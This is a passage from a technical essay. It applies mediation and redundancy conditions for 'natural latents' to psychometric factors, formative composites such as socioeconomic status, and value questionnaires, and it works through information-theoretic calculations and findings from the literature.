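Whether Alice's guarantee holds for s_i = 1/i depends on how the data is divided and on what Bob's latent has to explain. Suppose Alice and Bob divide the items into the square-numbered ones and the rest. Only the second group recovers F. Bob could use the answers to the square-numbered items as his latent, since they trivially mediate between the two groups, but they would leave 38% of the variance of F unexplained.

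The guarantee holds if Bob's latent must make every item independent of every other. The list of square-numbered answers doesn't do this, because the remaining items still depend on one another through F. By the zero–one law, any latent that makes the items independent determines F. The guarantee also holds if Alice and Bob split the items into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves, because both halves then have infinite sums.

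With slowly fading loadings, recovery also requires the right weights. If a researcher adds up the standardised answers in the 1/i sequence, the squared correlation of the total with F approaches 0.80 as items are added but never exceeds it, because the later items contribute little signal but as much noise as the early ones. Weighting each item by a_i/v_i avoids this problem, but the researcher has to know the loadings.

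### Loadings that fade too fast

If the signal-to-noise ratios fall as 1/i², the infinite questionnaire accounts for only 62% of the factor's variance. The factor still mediates exactly, so a researcher who checked only local independence would find nothing wrong. But a factor and its mirror image would correlate at just 0.24, even though they fit all the items equally well.

Testing for vanishing conditional dependence reveals the failure, because items 1 and 2 keep 72% of their original covariance even given the answers to all the later items.

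Psychometricians have argued about what can be proved from an infinite questionnaire since at least 1978, when Stanley Mulaik and Roderick McDonald examined how additional variables affect the indeterminacy of a single common factor. In *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* (2003), McDonald holds that a countably infinite domain of items defines an attribute uniquely. On this view, a ten-item questionnaire is a sample from a domain, such as all the items one could write about self-esteem, and the trait is what all the items in the domain have in common.

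This is correct for any given domain in which the loadings do not fade too fast. But ten items do not determine which domain they come from. If ten items have loadings of 0.6 on a factor F, one researcher could add infinitely many new items that depend on F, while another could instead add infinitely many that depend on the mirror image F*. Both domains satisfy a one-factor model exactly, and each has a fully determinate factor, but the two factors correlate at only 0.70, the same as before anyone added an item.

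In practice, psychologists write new items with a concept in mind, and two who share the concept are unlikely to extend a scale in opposite directions. But then the concept, rather than the original answers, selects the domain. This supports Steiger's complaint that appealing to further items assumes what it is supposed to show.

### Minor dependence between items

Ellis and Junker's theorem requires exact local independence, which real tests violate. The statistician William Stout proposed a weaker condition called *essential independence*. Among people with the same trait value, the variance of the average score must go to zero as the test gets longer, for every way of scoring the items within fixed limits. Items may still depend on one another as long as the dependence averages out.

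One of Stout's examples is a reading test with several questions about each passage. Suppose each passage has two questions, and their residual correlation is 0.2 because some readers already know the subject. The variance of the average score at a given level of ability is then 20% higher than with independent items, but it still goes to zero as the number of passages grows.

Stout also requires the average score to keep rising with the trait at a rate that doesn't shrink toward zero as the test grows. A test that meets both requirements is *essentially unidimensional*. Its average score recovers the trait, and the trait is unique up to an increasing transformation. Junker describes essential independence as the weakest form of local independence under which the usual methods of estimating a trait could be expected to work.

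Junker also proves that the reading test has no trait of the kind in the theorem. By Stout's uniqueness result, any candidate would be an increasing transformation of the original trait, so it would sort readers into the same groups. Two questions about the same passage are still dependent within those groups.

The mediation error of such a trait, measured in bits, grows with the number of passages on the test. If the residuals are normal, the two questions on each passage contribute about 0.03 bits, so a thousand passages contribute about 29 bits. Grouping the questions by passage reduces the error to zero.

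Bob might have a more detailed model that includes each reader's knowledge of every subject and makes all the questions independent. His latents would still determine Alice's trait by the zero–one law, because the trait is tail-measurable.

### Several factors

Many tests need more than one factor. Suppose infinitely many arithmetic items load 0.6 on general ability G alone, and infinitely many reading items load 0.6 on G and 0.4 on a reading skill R that is independent of G.

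All the items are independent given the pair (G, R). The pair is also tail-measurable, because after any finite set of items is removed, the remaining arithmetic items determine G, and the remaining reading items together with G determine R.

But some infinite subsets do not recover the pair. The arithmetic items carry no information about R. The reading items determine only the combination 0.6G + 0.4R, which accounts for 69% of the variance of G and 31% of the variance of R. If the ratio of the two loadings differed among the reading items, these items could separate G from R. Rozeboom (1982), in *The determinacy of common factors in large item domains*, derives bounds on how well items determine their factors and uses them to find when an infinite domain perfectly determines some of its factors but not others.

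The result again depends on how the items are divided. If each half of the test contains infinitely many items of both kinds, the pair (G, R) is an exact natural latent over the halves. If one half contains all the arithmetic items and the other all the reading items, G alone mediates, but the reading half is not enough to recover it.

No exact natural latent exists in this case. The arithmetic half determines G, and the reading half determines 0.6G + 0.4R. These are normal variables with a correlation of 0.83, so only a constant is a function of each. A constant does not mediate, because the halves share 0.85 bits of information. Adding items cannot help, since each half already has infinitely many.

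The sequence also violates conditional association. If a researcher selects only people with high G and very low R and people with low G and very high R, those who do well on an arithmetic item tend to do badly on a reading item.

A group factor may not even be tail-measurable. If only the five positive items of the Rosenberg scale share a wording effect, removing that finite set leaves nothing from which to infer the effect.

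### Exchangeable items

A single assumption about the answers, exchangeability, yields both mediation and redundancy. A sequence is *exchangeable* if reordering the items never changes the probability of a pattern of answers. Flips of a coin with unknown bias are exchangeable, for example, because all sequences of ten flips with seven heads are equally likely.

By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence has a latent given which its terms are independent and identically distributed. For yes-or-no items, this latent is the long-run share of yes answers, and it mediates because the answers are independent given it. By the law of large numbers, any infinite subset of the items has the same share, so each one recovers the latent. The normal one-factor model with equal loadings and equal error variances is another example, because its s_i are all equal and so have a positive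 lower bound.

De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence. If a hat contains one ticket marked yes and one marked no, and someone draws both, the two draws are exchangeable but always differ, so their covariance is negative. Draws that are independent and identically distributed given a latent cannot have a negative covariance.

Junker notes that exchangeability corresponds to items that all relate to the trait in the same way. Few questionnaires are like this, since some items are harder than others or measure the trait better. Junker and Ellis present their theorem as a counterpart to de Finetti's for items that differ. De Finetti's theorem uses exchangeability to justify a latent with identical items, while theirs uses conditional association and vanishing conditional dependence to justify a one-dimensional latent. Exchangeable yes-or-no sequences also satisfy both of Junker and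 Ellis's conditions.

With more than two possible answers, de Finetti's latent need not be a trait in the psychometric sense. For example, half of the respondents to an endless questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5 might always choose 3, while the other half choose 1 or 5 at random. The answers are exchangeable, and any infinite subset determines a person's response style. But the moderate group is more likely to answer at least 2 on one item, and the extreme group is more likely to answer 5 on another, so these two yes-or-no scores have a covariance of −0.06, which violates conditional association. The response style is an exact natural latent over any two infinite sets of items, but no ordering of the two styles makes every answer rise with the latent.

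All these results concern consistent recovery, and for a continuous factor an error in bits can persist even when recovery is consistent. In an infinite sequence of items with loadings of 0.6, the odd-numbered items determine F exactly and so do the even-numbered ones, so F is an exact natural latent over the two halves. In any long finite questionnaire, however, the error for either half stays close to half a bit. As the questionnaire gets longer, the missing half-bit concerns finer decimal places of F, and only an infinite sequence determines them all.

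For a latent with finitely many values, however, such as the two response styles, if the sequence recovers the latent consistently, the remaining uncertainty in bits also goes to zero as the questionnaire grows.

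## Why formative composites generally fail both conditions

A composite can be computed exactly from all its components, whereas no finite set of imperfect items recovers a factor exactly. Composites therefore avoid factor indeterminacy, but they have problems when some components are missing or when a researcher expects the composite to account for how the components relate to one another.

### Two kinds of formative variable

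*Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) argues that researchers use "formative" for two different things, and socioeconomic status can be either.

Suppose a sociologist defines socioeconomic status as a person's overall standing in a society. Education, income and occupational prestige all affect that standing, but so do other things, such as family connections. The model is:

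L = g_1 X_1 + g_2 X_2 + g_3 X_3 + d

Bollen and Bauldry call the three X's causal indicators. Each coefficient g_i is a claim about a causal effect, such as how much an extra year of schooling raises a person's standing if nothing else changes. As Diamantopoulos (2006) explains in *The error term in formative measurement models*, the disturbance d represents the causes that the model leaves out, not measurement error.

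An exact composite has no disturbance, and its weights are just numbers that the researcher picks or estimates. Its components need not have anything in common. One of Bollen and Bauldry's examples combines age, sex and race into a single number to compare their joint effect on an outcome with the effect of education. Education could have gone into the composite too, since no definition determines what belongs in it.

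A composite is calculated exactly from its recorded components, but the records can be wrong, as when people misreport their incomes. Kruasom warns against treating a composite as free of error just because the calculation is exact.

### What a fixed total does to its components

Take n independent components with the same distribution, and let C be their sum. Among people with the same value of C, the sum does not vary. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, so if v and c are the variance and covariance of the components within such a group:

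n v + n(n − 1) c = 0

The correlation between any two components in the group is c/v, which equals −1/(n − 1).

With three components, the correlation between any two at a fixed score is −0.5. Among people with the same status score, those with more education tend to have less income or less prestige, even if the three are unrelated in the population. The Adverse Childhood Experiences Scale is an extreme case, because among people with a score of exactly 1, a yes on any item means a no on the other nine.

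The components were independent to begin with, but conditioning on C makes them dependent, so C fails mediation.

The same result holds when the components are correlated, because the derivation requires only that they be interchangeable. Three components that correlate at 0.5 in the population correlate at −0.5 among people with the same total, just as three uncorrelated components do.

In a long index, any two components are only weakly correlated once the total is known. With 20 components the correlation is −0.05, and a researcher who checked residual correlations two at a time would probably ignore it. But the components are completely dependent as a set, because the total and any 19 of them determine the last one. If the components are fair coin flips and the total number of heads is known, two flips share about 0.002 bits of information, while one flip shares 0.96 bits with the other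 19.

### How much half of the components reveal

Half of n independent, equally weighted components explain half of the variance of C, however large n is. By contrast, half of the items in a hundred-item questionnaire, each with a loading of 0.6, explain about 97% of the variance of their common factor.

The table shows how the uncertainty about the total number of heads in 20 fair flips shrinks as someone sees more of them.

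| Flips seen | Share of variance explained | Uncertainty about the total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 25% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.7 |
| 15 | 75% | 2.2 |
| 19 | 95% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 |

The first ten flips remove only half a bit of uncertainty about the total and leave 2.7 bits. Half of a long index likewise provides only half a bit of information about its total, whereas half of a long reflective questionnaire provides all but half a bit of the information that the full questionnaire provides about the factor.

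The mediation error between the two halves is also large. The numbers of heads in the first ten flips and the last ten are independent, but once the total is known, each determines the other, and they share 2.2 bits of information.

No choice of weights can solve this problem. When the components are independent, a constant is an exact natural latent. Natural latents are unique, so a composite that varies cannot also be one.

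Adding a disturbance to a composite L brings it closer to satisfying mediation but further from satisfying redundancy. Suppose three independent components of status have equal coefficients, and the disturbance accounts for half of the variance of L. Given L, the components correlate at −0.2, compared with −0.5 without the disturbance. But all three together now explain only half of the variance of L, whereas without the disturbance they determine it completely.

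### Why dropping one component looks harmless

The total appears to satisfy weak redundancy, because 19 of the 20 flips explain 95% of its variance and an index that omits one flip correlates at 0.97 with the full index.

Measured in bits, however, the uncertainty about the total is the same whether the index has 20 flips or 2,000. One missing flip leaves one bit, because the other flips reveal nothing about it. If the missing component is continuous, the remaining uncertainty is infinite. Squared error looks smaller in a longer index only because researchers compare it with the variance of the total, which grows with every component.

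Dropping a component from a composite loses less information, measured by squared error, when the components are correlated. If socioeconomic status is the total of three components and one is dropped, the other two explain 67% of the total's variance when the components are independent and 89% when they correlate at 0.5.

A 5% loss may be acceptable for ranking countries on a 20-part index, but that figure is an average, and the loss can be much larger in some cases. Bollen and Bauldry discuss a measure of social interaction made up of time spent with friends, family, strangers and coworkers. Leaving out coworkers would make little difference for a retired person, but it would make someone who lives alone and works in a busy office look isolated.

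Leaving out a causal indicator can bias the coefficients of the remaining ones if they correlate with it. Dropping one reflective item has no such effect, because it does not change how the remaining items depend on the factor.

### The sum score of a reflective questionnaire

Researchers usually score reflective questionnaires by adding up the answers, and the sum is also a composite. Because its components share a factor, the sum is much easier to recover from part of the data than a formative composite is.

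If the two half-scores have equal variances and correlate at r, the squared correlation between either half-score and the sum score is (1 + r)/2. This is one half when the half-scores are independent and approaches 1 as r does. With 20 items and loadings of 0.6, the half-scores correlate at 0.85, so each one accounts for 92% of the variance of the sum score. With 100 items, each accounts for 98%. By squared error, the sum score is therefore close to redundant.

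But the sum score still fails mediation, because subtracting one half-score from the total gives the other. Suppose people answer the 20 items in whole points, with a standard deviation of about one point per item. The half-scores share about 0.9 bits of information when the total is unknown and 2.9 bits when it is known. With 100 items, they share about 4 bits given the total. A constant would be a better mediator than the sum score, even though, in the normal model with equal loadings, the sum score contains all the information about F that the answers do.

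A composite of exact copies is an exception. The sum of two error-free thermometer readings of the same temperature satisfies both conditions, but either reading alone gives the same information.

The average frequencies in Wentworth and Lorell's example of the biased die have the same problem as the sum score. After a thousand rolls, the frequencies of the six faces are very close to the bias, but the rolls are dependent given these frequencies. Someone who knows the frequencies and all the rolls except one can work out the missing roll by counting the faces.

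The same thing happens with Carol's coin. Her two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits of information, but about 5.1 bits given the total number of heads in both batches.

The extra dependence comes from the last digits of the total. They carry almost no information about the bias, but they fix the sum exactly, so a higher count in one batch means an equally lower count in the other. Adding the right amount of noise to the total obscures those digits and restores mediation. For the coin, resampling the bias given all the flips adds the right amount. If the coin is roughly fair, this noise has a standard deviation of only about one percentage point.

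The half-scores of the 20-item sum score are positively correlated when the total is unknown, because they share the factor, and have a correlation of −1 when the total is known exactly. Given a slightly blurred total, their correlation lies between these values, and it is zero when noise makes up about 8% of the blurred score's variance.

| Latent for 20 items | Share of variance recovered from half the items | Mediation error between half-scores (bits) |
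|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 0.9 |
| Sum score | 92% | 2.9 |
| Sum score with 8% noise | 85% | 0 |

A disturbance can supply this noise. Suppose that education, income and prestige are normally distributed, have pairwise correlations of 0.5 and affect L equally. If the disturbance accounts for exactly a quarter of the variance of L, the three causes are independent given L. Their joint distribution with L is then the same as that of three indicators with loadings of 0.71 and their common factor, although here the indicators cause the latent rather than the reverse.

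So a variable defined by its causes can satisfy mediation exactly. But the size of the disturbance depends on the causes the researcher left out, and there is no reason to expect it to be exactly a quarter.

### Thomson's sampling model

In the 1910s, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative to Spearman's general factor. He suggested that the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities, and that every test draws on many of them. Test scores would then correlate because the tests draw on some of the same abilities.

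*g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay on the statistical case for general intelligence, describes a simulation of a slight variant of this model. The simulation has 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, 500 of which form a common pool. Each test score is the sum of a random selection from the pool, some abilities specific to that test, and a little noise. Only three abilities contribute to all 11 tests. Yet for 1,000 simulated people, a standard test does not reject the one-factor model (p = 0.709), and the single factor accounts for 48% of the variance.

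Let G be the sum of the 500 abilities in the pool. When the abilities themselves are the variables, G is an ordinary composite of independent components. It fails the redundancy condition because half of the abilities account for only half of its variance, and it fails the mediation condition because fixing G makes the abilities dependent.

G comes much closer to satisfying the mediation condition over the tests. Two of the simulated tests use 326 and 313 abilities from the pool of 500. By chance, they should share about 326 × 313/500, or 204, abilities. If they share exactly that many, their covariance given G is zero. The overlap will typically differ from 204 by about five, which leaves a correlation of only about 0.03 between the two tests given G.

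Such chance differences add up to an expected mediation error of about 0.01 bits over all 11 tests. By comparison, the dependence between the tests is about 4 bits when G is unknown.

G is also nearly the same variable as the factor in the simulation. One test uses 478 abilities from the pool and 28 of its own, which implies a correlation of 0.95 with G, and its estimated loading on the factor is 0.955. Another uses 229 from the pool and 473 of its own, which implies a correlation of 0.39, and its loading is 0.416. If the tests load on G as estimated, all 11 recover about 95% of its variance. The first five recover 93%, and the other six 88%.

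The same sum is therefore a poor latent for the abilities but a good one for the tests, because each test contains a large random selection from the pool and so carries information about the whole sum. An index of education, income and prestige lacks this property, since income is not a sample of the other two.

The essay concludes that correlations between tests don't support a single underlying cause of intelligence. That seems right, and the simulation demonstrates it convincingly. But a variable can be useful for translating between models without being a single cause. If Bob explains the test scores with a list of all 2,766 abilities, he can calculate G from his list. Calling the factor a myth is fair if "factor" means a single cause, but less fair if it means a summary that other accurate models would have to contain.

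This may not apply to real intelligence tests. According to the essay, real test batteries fail the one-factor test that the simulated scores pass, so this simple form of Thomson's model produces scores that fit a single factor better than real scores do.

Researchers could not tell the two models apart by collecting more correlations because, according to *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of notes, the sampling model can come arbitrarily close to any correlations that a factor model produces. The notes suggest looking at the geometry of the scores instead. If there are fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores must lie on a line, plane or similar flat surface within the space of possible scores. A model with more abilities than tests seems to have no such restriction.

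### Mediating between effects

A formative variable that has effects of its own can mediate between those effects, even if it does not mediate between its components. Bollen and Bauldry illustrate this with perceived health, using data on 483 people from a 1991 American survey. They treat three experiences as causes of perceived health: being ill enough to see a doctor in the past year, being hospitalised or disabled in that year, and being hospitalised or disabled in the four years before it. Perceived health in turn affects how people rate their health and their satisfaction with it.

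In this model, perceived health is an ordinary common factor of the two ratings, so it mediates between them. It also mediates between the block of three experiences and the block of two ratings, because the experiences affect the ratings only through it.

Redundancy over these two blocks depends on how much of the variance of perceived health each block recovers. If the ratings had loadings of 0.8, they would recover 78% of it. The experiences can recover most of it only if the disturbance is small, which seems unlikely because many other things influence how healthy people feel.

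An exact composite can also mediate between effects, but Bollen and Bauldry consider this a strong assumption. If education, income and prestige affect health and voting only through a socioeconomic index, their relative importance must be the same for both outcomes. For example, if income matters twice as much as education for health, it must also matter twice as much as education for voting.

Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) conclude that researchers must consider a construct's outcomes to justify treating it as formative. *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, by Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, similarly examines whether such a construct can function as a single point in a larger model.

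Total cholesterol does not mediate between its components and heart disease. Its two main components, HDL and LDL, affect the disease differently, so two people with the same total can have different risks.

An index is also usually hard to recover from its outcomes. If ten outcomes each correlate at 0.3 with socioeconomic status and are otherwise unrelated, together they recover only half of its variance.

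### The dispute over formative measurement

Edwards thinks researchers should abandon formative measurement altogether, partly because he considers formative constructs ambiguous. Survey designers would reject an item that asked for one rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, because nobody could tell what the rating meant. Edwards argues that adding up three separate ratings creates the same ambiguity.

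A common factor also doesn't determine how a person answered each item, but the remaining variation is specific to each item. In a composite, fixing the total makes the components trade off against one another.

Edwards also objects that the meaning of a composite depends on the variances of its components. A sum of shoe size and monthly rent, for example, varies almost entirely with rent. Standardising the components avoids this, but the researcher still has to choose the weights.

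If the weights come from the data, they depend on the outcome the composite is supposed to predict. Suppose one study gives education, income and prestige weights of 3, 2 and 1, because these best predict life expectancy, and another gives them weights of 1, 2 and 3 to predict happiness. If the components are standardised and independent, the two versions of "socioeconomic status" correlate at 0.71. If the components correlate at 0.5, the correlation is 0.92, so this objection is less serious when the components are correlated.

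Bollen has replied that the coefficients of causal indicators should not change with the outcome, except through sampling error and changes of scale, and that the model is wrong if they do. Bollen and Bauldry suggest that the two sides have different variables in mind. The weights of a composite may change whenever the outcome changes, but the effects of education and income on a person's real standing should not.

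This explains much of the disagreement, but defenders of causal indicators still have to show that there is a real variable for the components to affect.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, answer seven common criticisms, including the claims that formative constructs do not exist apart from their indicators and that having several dimensions is a liability. They argue that critics often confuse causal indicators with composites, use circular reasoning, or blame causal indicators for problems that all indicators have. They call their article a minority report. Guyon (2018), in *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, agrees that theirs is the minority view and sides with the majority. In Guyon's view, a psychological attribute must have perceptible manifestations, so causes alone cannot define one. Guyon accepts socioeconomic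 status as an index without an error term, but not as a latent variable.

Edwards proposes several alternatives. A researcher could measure each component with several reflective items, or ask people directly how high they are on the social ladder. If the construct is only a label for its components, the researcher can drop it and analyse the components together. The advantage of asking people directly is that status then has effects of its own, so one can test whether status mediates between those effects and how well they recover it.

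*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* defends a more modest use of composites, in which an index summarises how well a set of traits predicts one stated criterion and need not cause anything. The proposal is modelled on the biological concept of adaptedness. A flying lemur's gliding membrane, night vision and camouflage are very different traits, but a biologist can weight each by how well it predicts survival. A different criterion, such as reproduction, should give different weights, so the instability that worries Edwards is intended.

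An index that best predicts a criterion satisfies mediation over a different division of the data, with the components as one block and the criterion as the other. In a linear model with normal variables, the index contains all the information the components provide about the criterion, so the mediation is exact. Redundancy still usually fails. If cognitive and personality traits explain 30% of the variance in lifetime income, then income explains only 30% of the variance in the index.

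The proposal seems sensible for indices with an obvious purpose, but its own example of an unpromising case is socioeconomic status, for which no single criterion stands out. Prediction is also an easy test to pass. *g, a Statistical Myth* jokes that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and attractiveness would probably predict success in life better than IQ alone, but few people would take such a score for a single trait.

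### Is failing the conditions a defect?

Many indices are not meant to satisfy the redundancy or mediation condition. Demographers define population change in terms of births, deaths and migration, and they don't expect to work it out from births alone or to use it to explain why births and deaths are related.

Alice has no guarantee that a composite in her model will translate into Bob's. If the components are independent, Bob may not need a latent, and nothing in his model has to correspond to the composite. But Alice and Bob observe the same components, so she can give him the formula. The guarantee matters for concepts like temperature or self-esteem, which people may share without having agreed on a formula.

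Failing the conditions becomes a defect when researchers use an index as if it were a factor. Suppose one study measures socioeconomic status by education and income, and another by income and prestige. If the components are independent and equally weighted, the two indices correlate at only 0.5. If every pair of components correlates at 0.5, the indices correlate at 0.83. With reflective items, both studies would be estimating the same factor and could improve their estimates by adding items. Adding components to the two indices would make them agree more closely only if the new components overlapped or correlated with the old ones.

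## Checking the conditions on real data

A researcher can usually predict from a formative index's formula alone that it will fail the conditions. A reflective questionnaire may come close to meeting them, but checking this requires data on how people answered. No study appears to have tested both mediation and redundancy on data about human values or preferences. But ordinary psychometric tools are enough for such a test, and several of the numbers it needs have already been published.

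### Four steps

A researcher could check a questionnaire as follows:

1. Fit a one-factor model and estimate the loadings.
2. Look for dependence between items that the factor leaves unexplained.
3. Split the items into two halves at random, estimate the factor from each half, and compare the estimates.
4. Repeat the comparison with subsets chosen by content, such as positive items against negative ones.

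The first two steps concern mediation and the last two concern redundancy.

A model that fits well in step 1 reproduces the correlations between items, but those correlations may be so small that the items carry little information about the factor. With three items, the model fits almost automatically, because three loadings can reproduce any three positive correlations as long as no loading has to exceed 1.

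VanderWeele, in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, describes how fit can mislead. If anxiety and depression cause each other, then after these effects have continued for a while, a factor analysis of answers from a single occasion will often find one factor, even if the items measure two. A natural latent over those answers need not be a single cause, so this is not an objection to one. But the two factors could become distinguishable again after a treatment that relieves only anxiety.

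Data from one trait can also appear to come from two. VanderWeele simulated 1,000 people answering six items with loadings of 0.9 on a single trait, then cut off the low end of three items and the high end of the other three. A one-factor model clearly failed to fit, while a two-factor model fitted well (p = 0.88). Positive and negative items may behave like this, since someone who strongly rejects a pessimistic statement need not be very optimistic. The six items are still exactly independent given the trait, so the failure of a linear model does not refute mediation. The cutoffs affect redundancy more, because three of the items distinguish mainly between people high on the trait and the other three between people low on it.

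In step 2, the size of a residual correlation matters more than its statistical significance. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, warn that the usual fit statistics depend heavily on a test's power. A test may reject a model over a residual correlation of 0.02 (0.0003 bits) in a large sample, yet miss one of 0.3 (0.07 bits) in a small sample. Knoppen and Saris therefore consider both the estimated size of each parameter that a model leaves out and the test's power to detect it.

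Step 3 produces a correlation r between the two estimates. If the one-factor model is true and the halves are equally good, r is the share of the factor's variance that each half recovers, and the stochastic redundancy error for either half is ½ log₂(1 + r). A factor starts to beat a constant at an S of about 10.4, where r is about 0.84 and the reliability of the whole questionnaire is about 0.91, higher than the 0.7 that psychologists commonly accept.

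A high r does not show what the halves have in common. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 items with loadings of 0.6, ten for each of two unrelated traits. If each half contains five items for each trait, the half-scores correlate at 0.74. If the researcher puts each trait's items in a separate half, the correlation is zero. Random halves hide group factors like these because each half usually contains items from every group.

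Step 4 can reveal group factors, but only those the researcher thinks to look for. Twenty items can be split into equal halves in 92,378 ways, and a few of these will give low correlations by chance. A low correlation between content-based subsets may mean that the subsets measure different things or that they are noisy. To tell which, the researcher has to compare the correlations between subsets with those within them.

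### Searching for triples

In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell propose searching a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. This test does not require fitting a factor model.

The test works because one of the observed variables can serve as the latent. If X_1 mediates between X_2 and X_3, it satisfies the mediation condition over them. The test's other two requirements are the stochastic redundancy conditions for X_1, so if all three hold, X_1 is a stochastic natural latent over X_2 and X_3. Three unrelated variables also pass, so a researcher has to check that the variables depend on one another.

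Once they find such a triple, Wentworth and Lorell would compute the feature that all three variables share, which would be a deterministic latent.

Single questionnaire items will rarely pass this test, because each is too noisy to stand in for the factor. Two items with loadings of 0.6 correlate at 0.36, and they still correlate at 0.26 among people who gave the same answer to a third such item. The table shows the corresponding figures in bits, along with those for larger blocks of items.

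| Three variables | Information two of them share (bits) | Information they still share given the third (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Single items | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Blocks of 10 items | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Blocks of 100 items | 2.43 | 0.20 |
| Blocks of 10 items, trait with two classes | 0.88 | 0.05 |

An error of 0.05 bits for single items is half the information the two items share. A researcher who set a fixed tolerance in bits would tend to accept the weakest items, because they share little information.

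With blocks, the third variable accounts for most of the dependence. As the blocks get longer, the remainder for a normal factor shrinks as a share of the total but rises towards 0.21 bits, for the same reason that two halves of a questionnaire, however long, never fully agree when agreement is measured in bits. For a trait with two classes, the remainder goes to zero. The search is therefore best suited to categories, or to variables that are already averages of many measurements.

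### Outside variables

All these checks use only the questionnaire answers. But researchers usually want a factor so they can relate it to something else, such as health or income, and they assume they can then ignore the individual items.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, show how to test this assumption. They call a factor model *structural* if the items have no effects of their own and if outside influences reach the items only through the factor. Any outside variable Z, such as a treatment or a later illness, is then independent of the items given F. For standardised items, this implies:

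E(X_i | Z = z) = a_i × E(F | Z = z)

The difference between two groups on an item must therefore equal their difference on F multiplied by the item's loading. If a treatment raises F by half a standard deviation, an item with a loading of 0.8 should rise by 0.4 and an item with a loading of 0.4 should rise by 0.2. F is unobserved, but a researcher can divide each item's difference by its loading and check whether the results agree. If the treatment changes one item but not another, the structural model is false, even if the one-factor model fits well.

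The same logic applies to outcomes. For example, a researcher can compare the earlier answers of people who later died with those of survivors. The researcher does not need to adjust for confounders because, under a structural model, anything that affects both F and the outcome reaches the items only through F, so it changes them in proportion to their loadings.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt apply the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five items rated from 1 to 7. Psychologists regard it as a good scale, with high reliability and a single factor that explains much of the variance. The data come from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. In an earlier analysis of about 13,000 participants, the most satisfied third had a 26% lower risk of dying within four years than the least satisfied third, after adjustment for many other characteristics.

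The five items did not all show this association. Four had risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85, but the fifth, which asks whether people would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over, had a ratio of 0.98. A weak loading could bring an item's ratio closer to 1, so these figures alone do not refute the structural model.

The formal test accounts for the loadings. With 12,135 people and mortality as the outside variable, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt obtained a chi-square statistic of 57.25 on 4 degrees of freedom. If the structural model were true, a value this large would occur about once in 100 billion samples.

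This version of the test assumes that the items' errors are independent, so residual dependence could cause a false rejection. A second version does not need the loadings and checks only whether the differences between any two groups follow the same pattern across the items. It requires at least three groups. With 10,362 people divided into four groups by survival and earlier physical activity, the second test gave a statistic of 141.73 on 8 degrees of freedom.

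The second result is convincing evidence against the structural model, but it does not isolate mortality, because the groups also exercised different amounts. Both versions also assume that each item rises linearly with the factor. A seven-point item on which many people give the highest answer could violate this assumption even if the factor were structural.

The test checks a further condition beyond local independence, that I(X; Z | F) = 0, where X is the full set of items, Z is the outside variable and F is the factor. In natural latent terms, the factor must mediate between the questionnaire as one block and the outside variable as another. Local independence can hold exactly even if one item affects mortality and the other four do not. The items can also influence one another and still relate to mortality only through the factor.

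The rejection therefore leaves open whether life satisfaction is an approximate natural latent over the five answers. But once the data include mortality, the single factor no longer accounts for all the dependence. The test also does not measure redundancy, so a factor that the items barely reveal could pass it, and probably would in a small sample.

The scale may still be a reasonable summary of how satisfied people are, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt do not conclude that researchers should abandon it. Dropping the fifth item might make the remaining four agree on mortality, but those four could still differ on other outcomes. They recommend testing a scale against many treatments and outcomes before treating its factor as structural, and analysing the items separately until then.

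### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values originally distinguished ten basic values, such as power, achievement and benevolence. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values by asking respondents to rate how similar they are to the person in each of 40 short descriptions.

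Knoppen and Saris used the answers of 395 German students to test a model with one factor for each value. The model fitted badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.83 (researchers usually want at least 0.90). They also found 78 places where the model might be wrong.

Knoppen and Saris blame the choice of items, which Schwartz selected to cover as much of each value's meaning as possible. Two of the three power items are about controlling other people, while the third is about being rich, which could just as well be an achievement. Of the four achievement items, two concern recognition and two concern reaching goals, so each pair should remain correlated given a single achievement factor. They propose 15 narrower values instead, with recognition and reaching goals separated.

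Schwartz later expanded the theory to 19 values, and the revised questionnaire has three items for each. With so few items, reliability is more informative than the fit of a one-factor model. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports Cronbach's alphas between 0.47 and 0.81, averaging 0.69, from 9,590 people who took the revised questionnaire.

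If the three items for a value follow a one-factor model with equal loadings, alpha equals ρ², and the other figures in the table follow from it.

| Value | Implied loading | Variance recovered from one item | From two items | From all three (alpha) | Minimum correlation between admissible factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humility (lowest) | 0.48 | 23% | 37% | 47% | −0.06 |
| Average of the 19 | 0.65 | 43% | 60% | 69% | 0.38 |
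| Concern for nature (highest) | 0.77 | 59% | 74% | 81% | 0.62 |

These results are poor for redundancy, even on the favourable assumption that mediation is exact. When the three items on concern for nature are split into one item and the other two, the factor has a total error of 0.79 bits, compared with 0.41 for a constant. For humility, two factors that fit the answers equally well could be slightly negatively correlated.

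In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch concluded from the answers of 53,472 people that the questionnaire measures 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. That may well be enough to compare the average values of large groups, because individual errors mostly cancel out, but not to recover one person's factor from part of the questionnaire.

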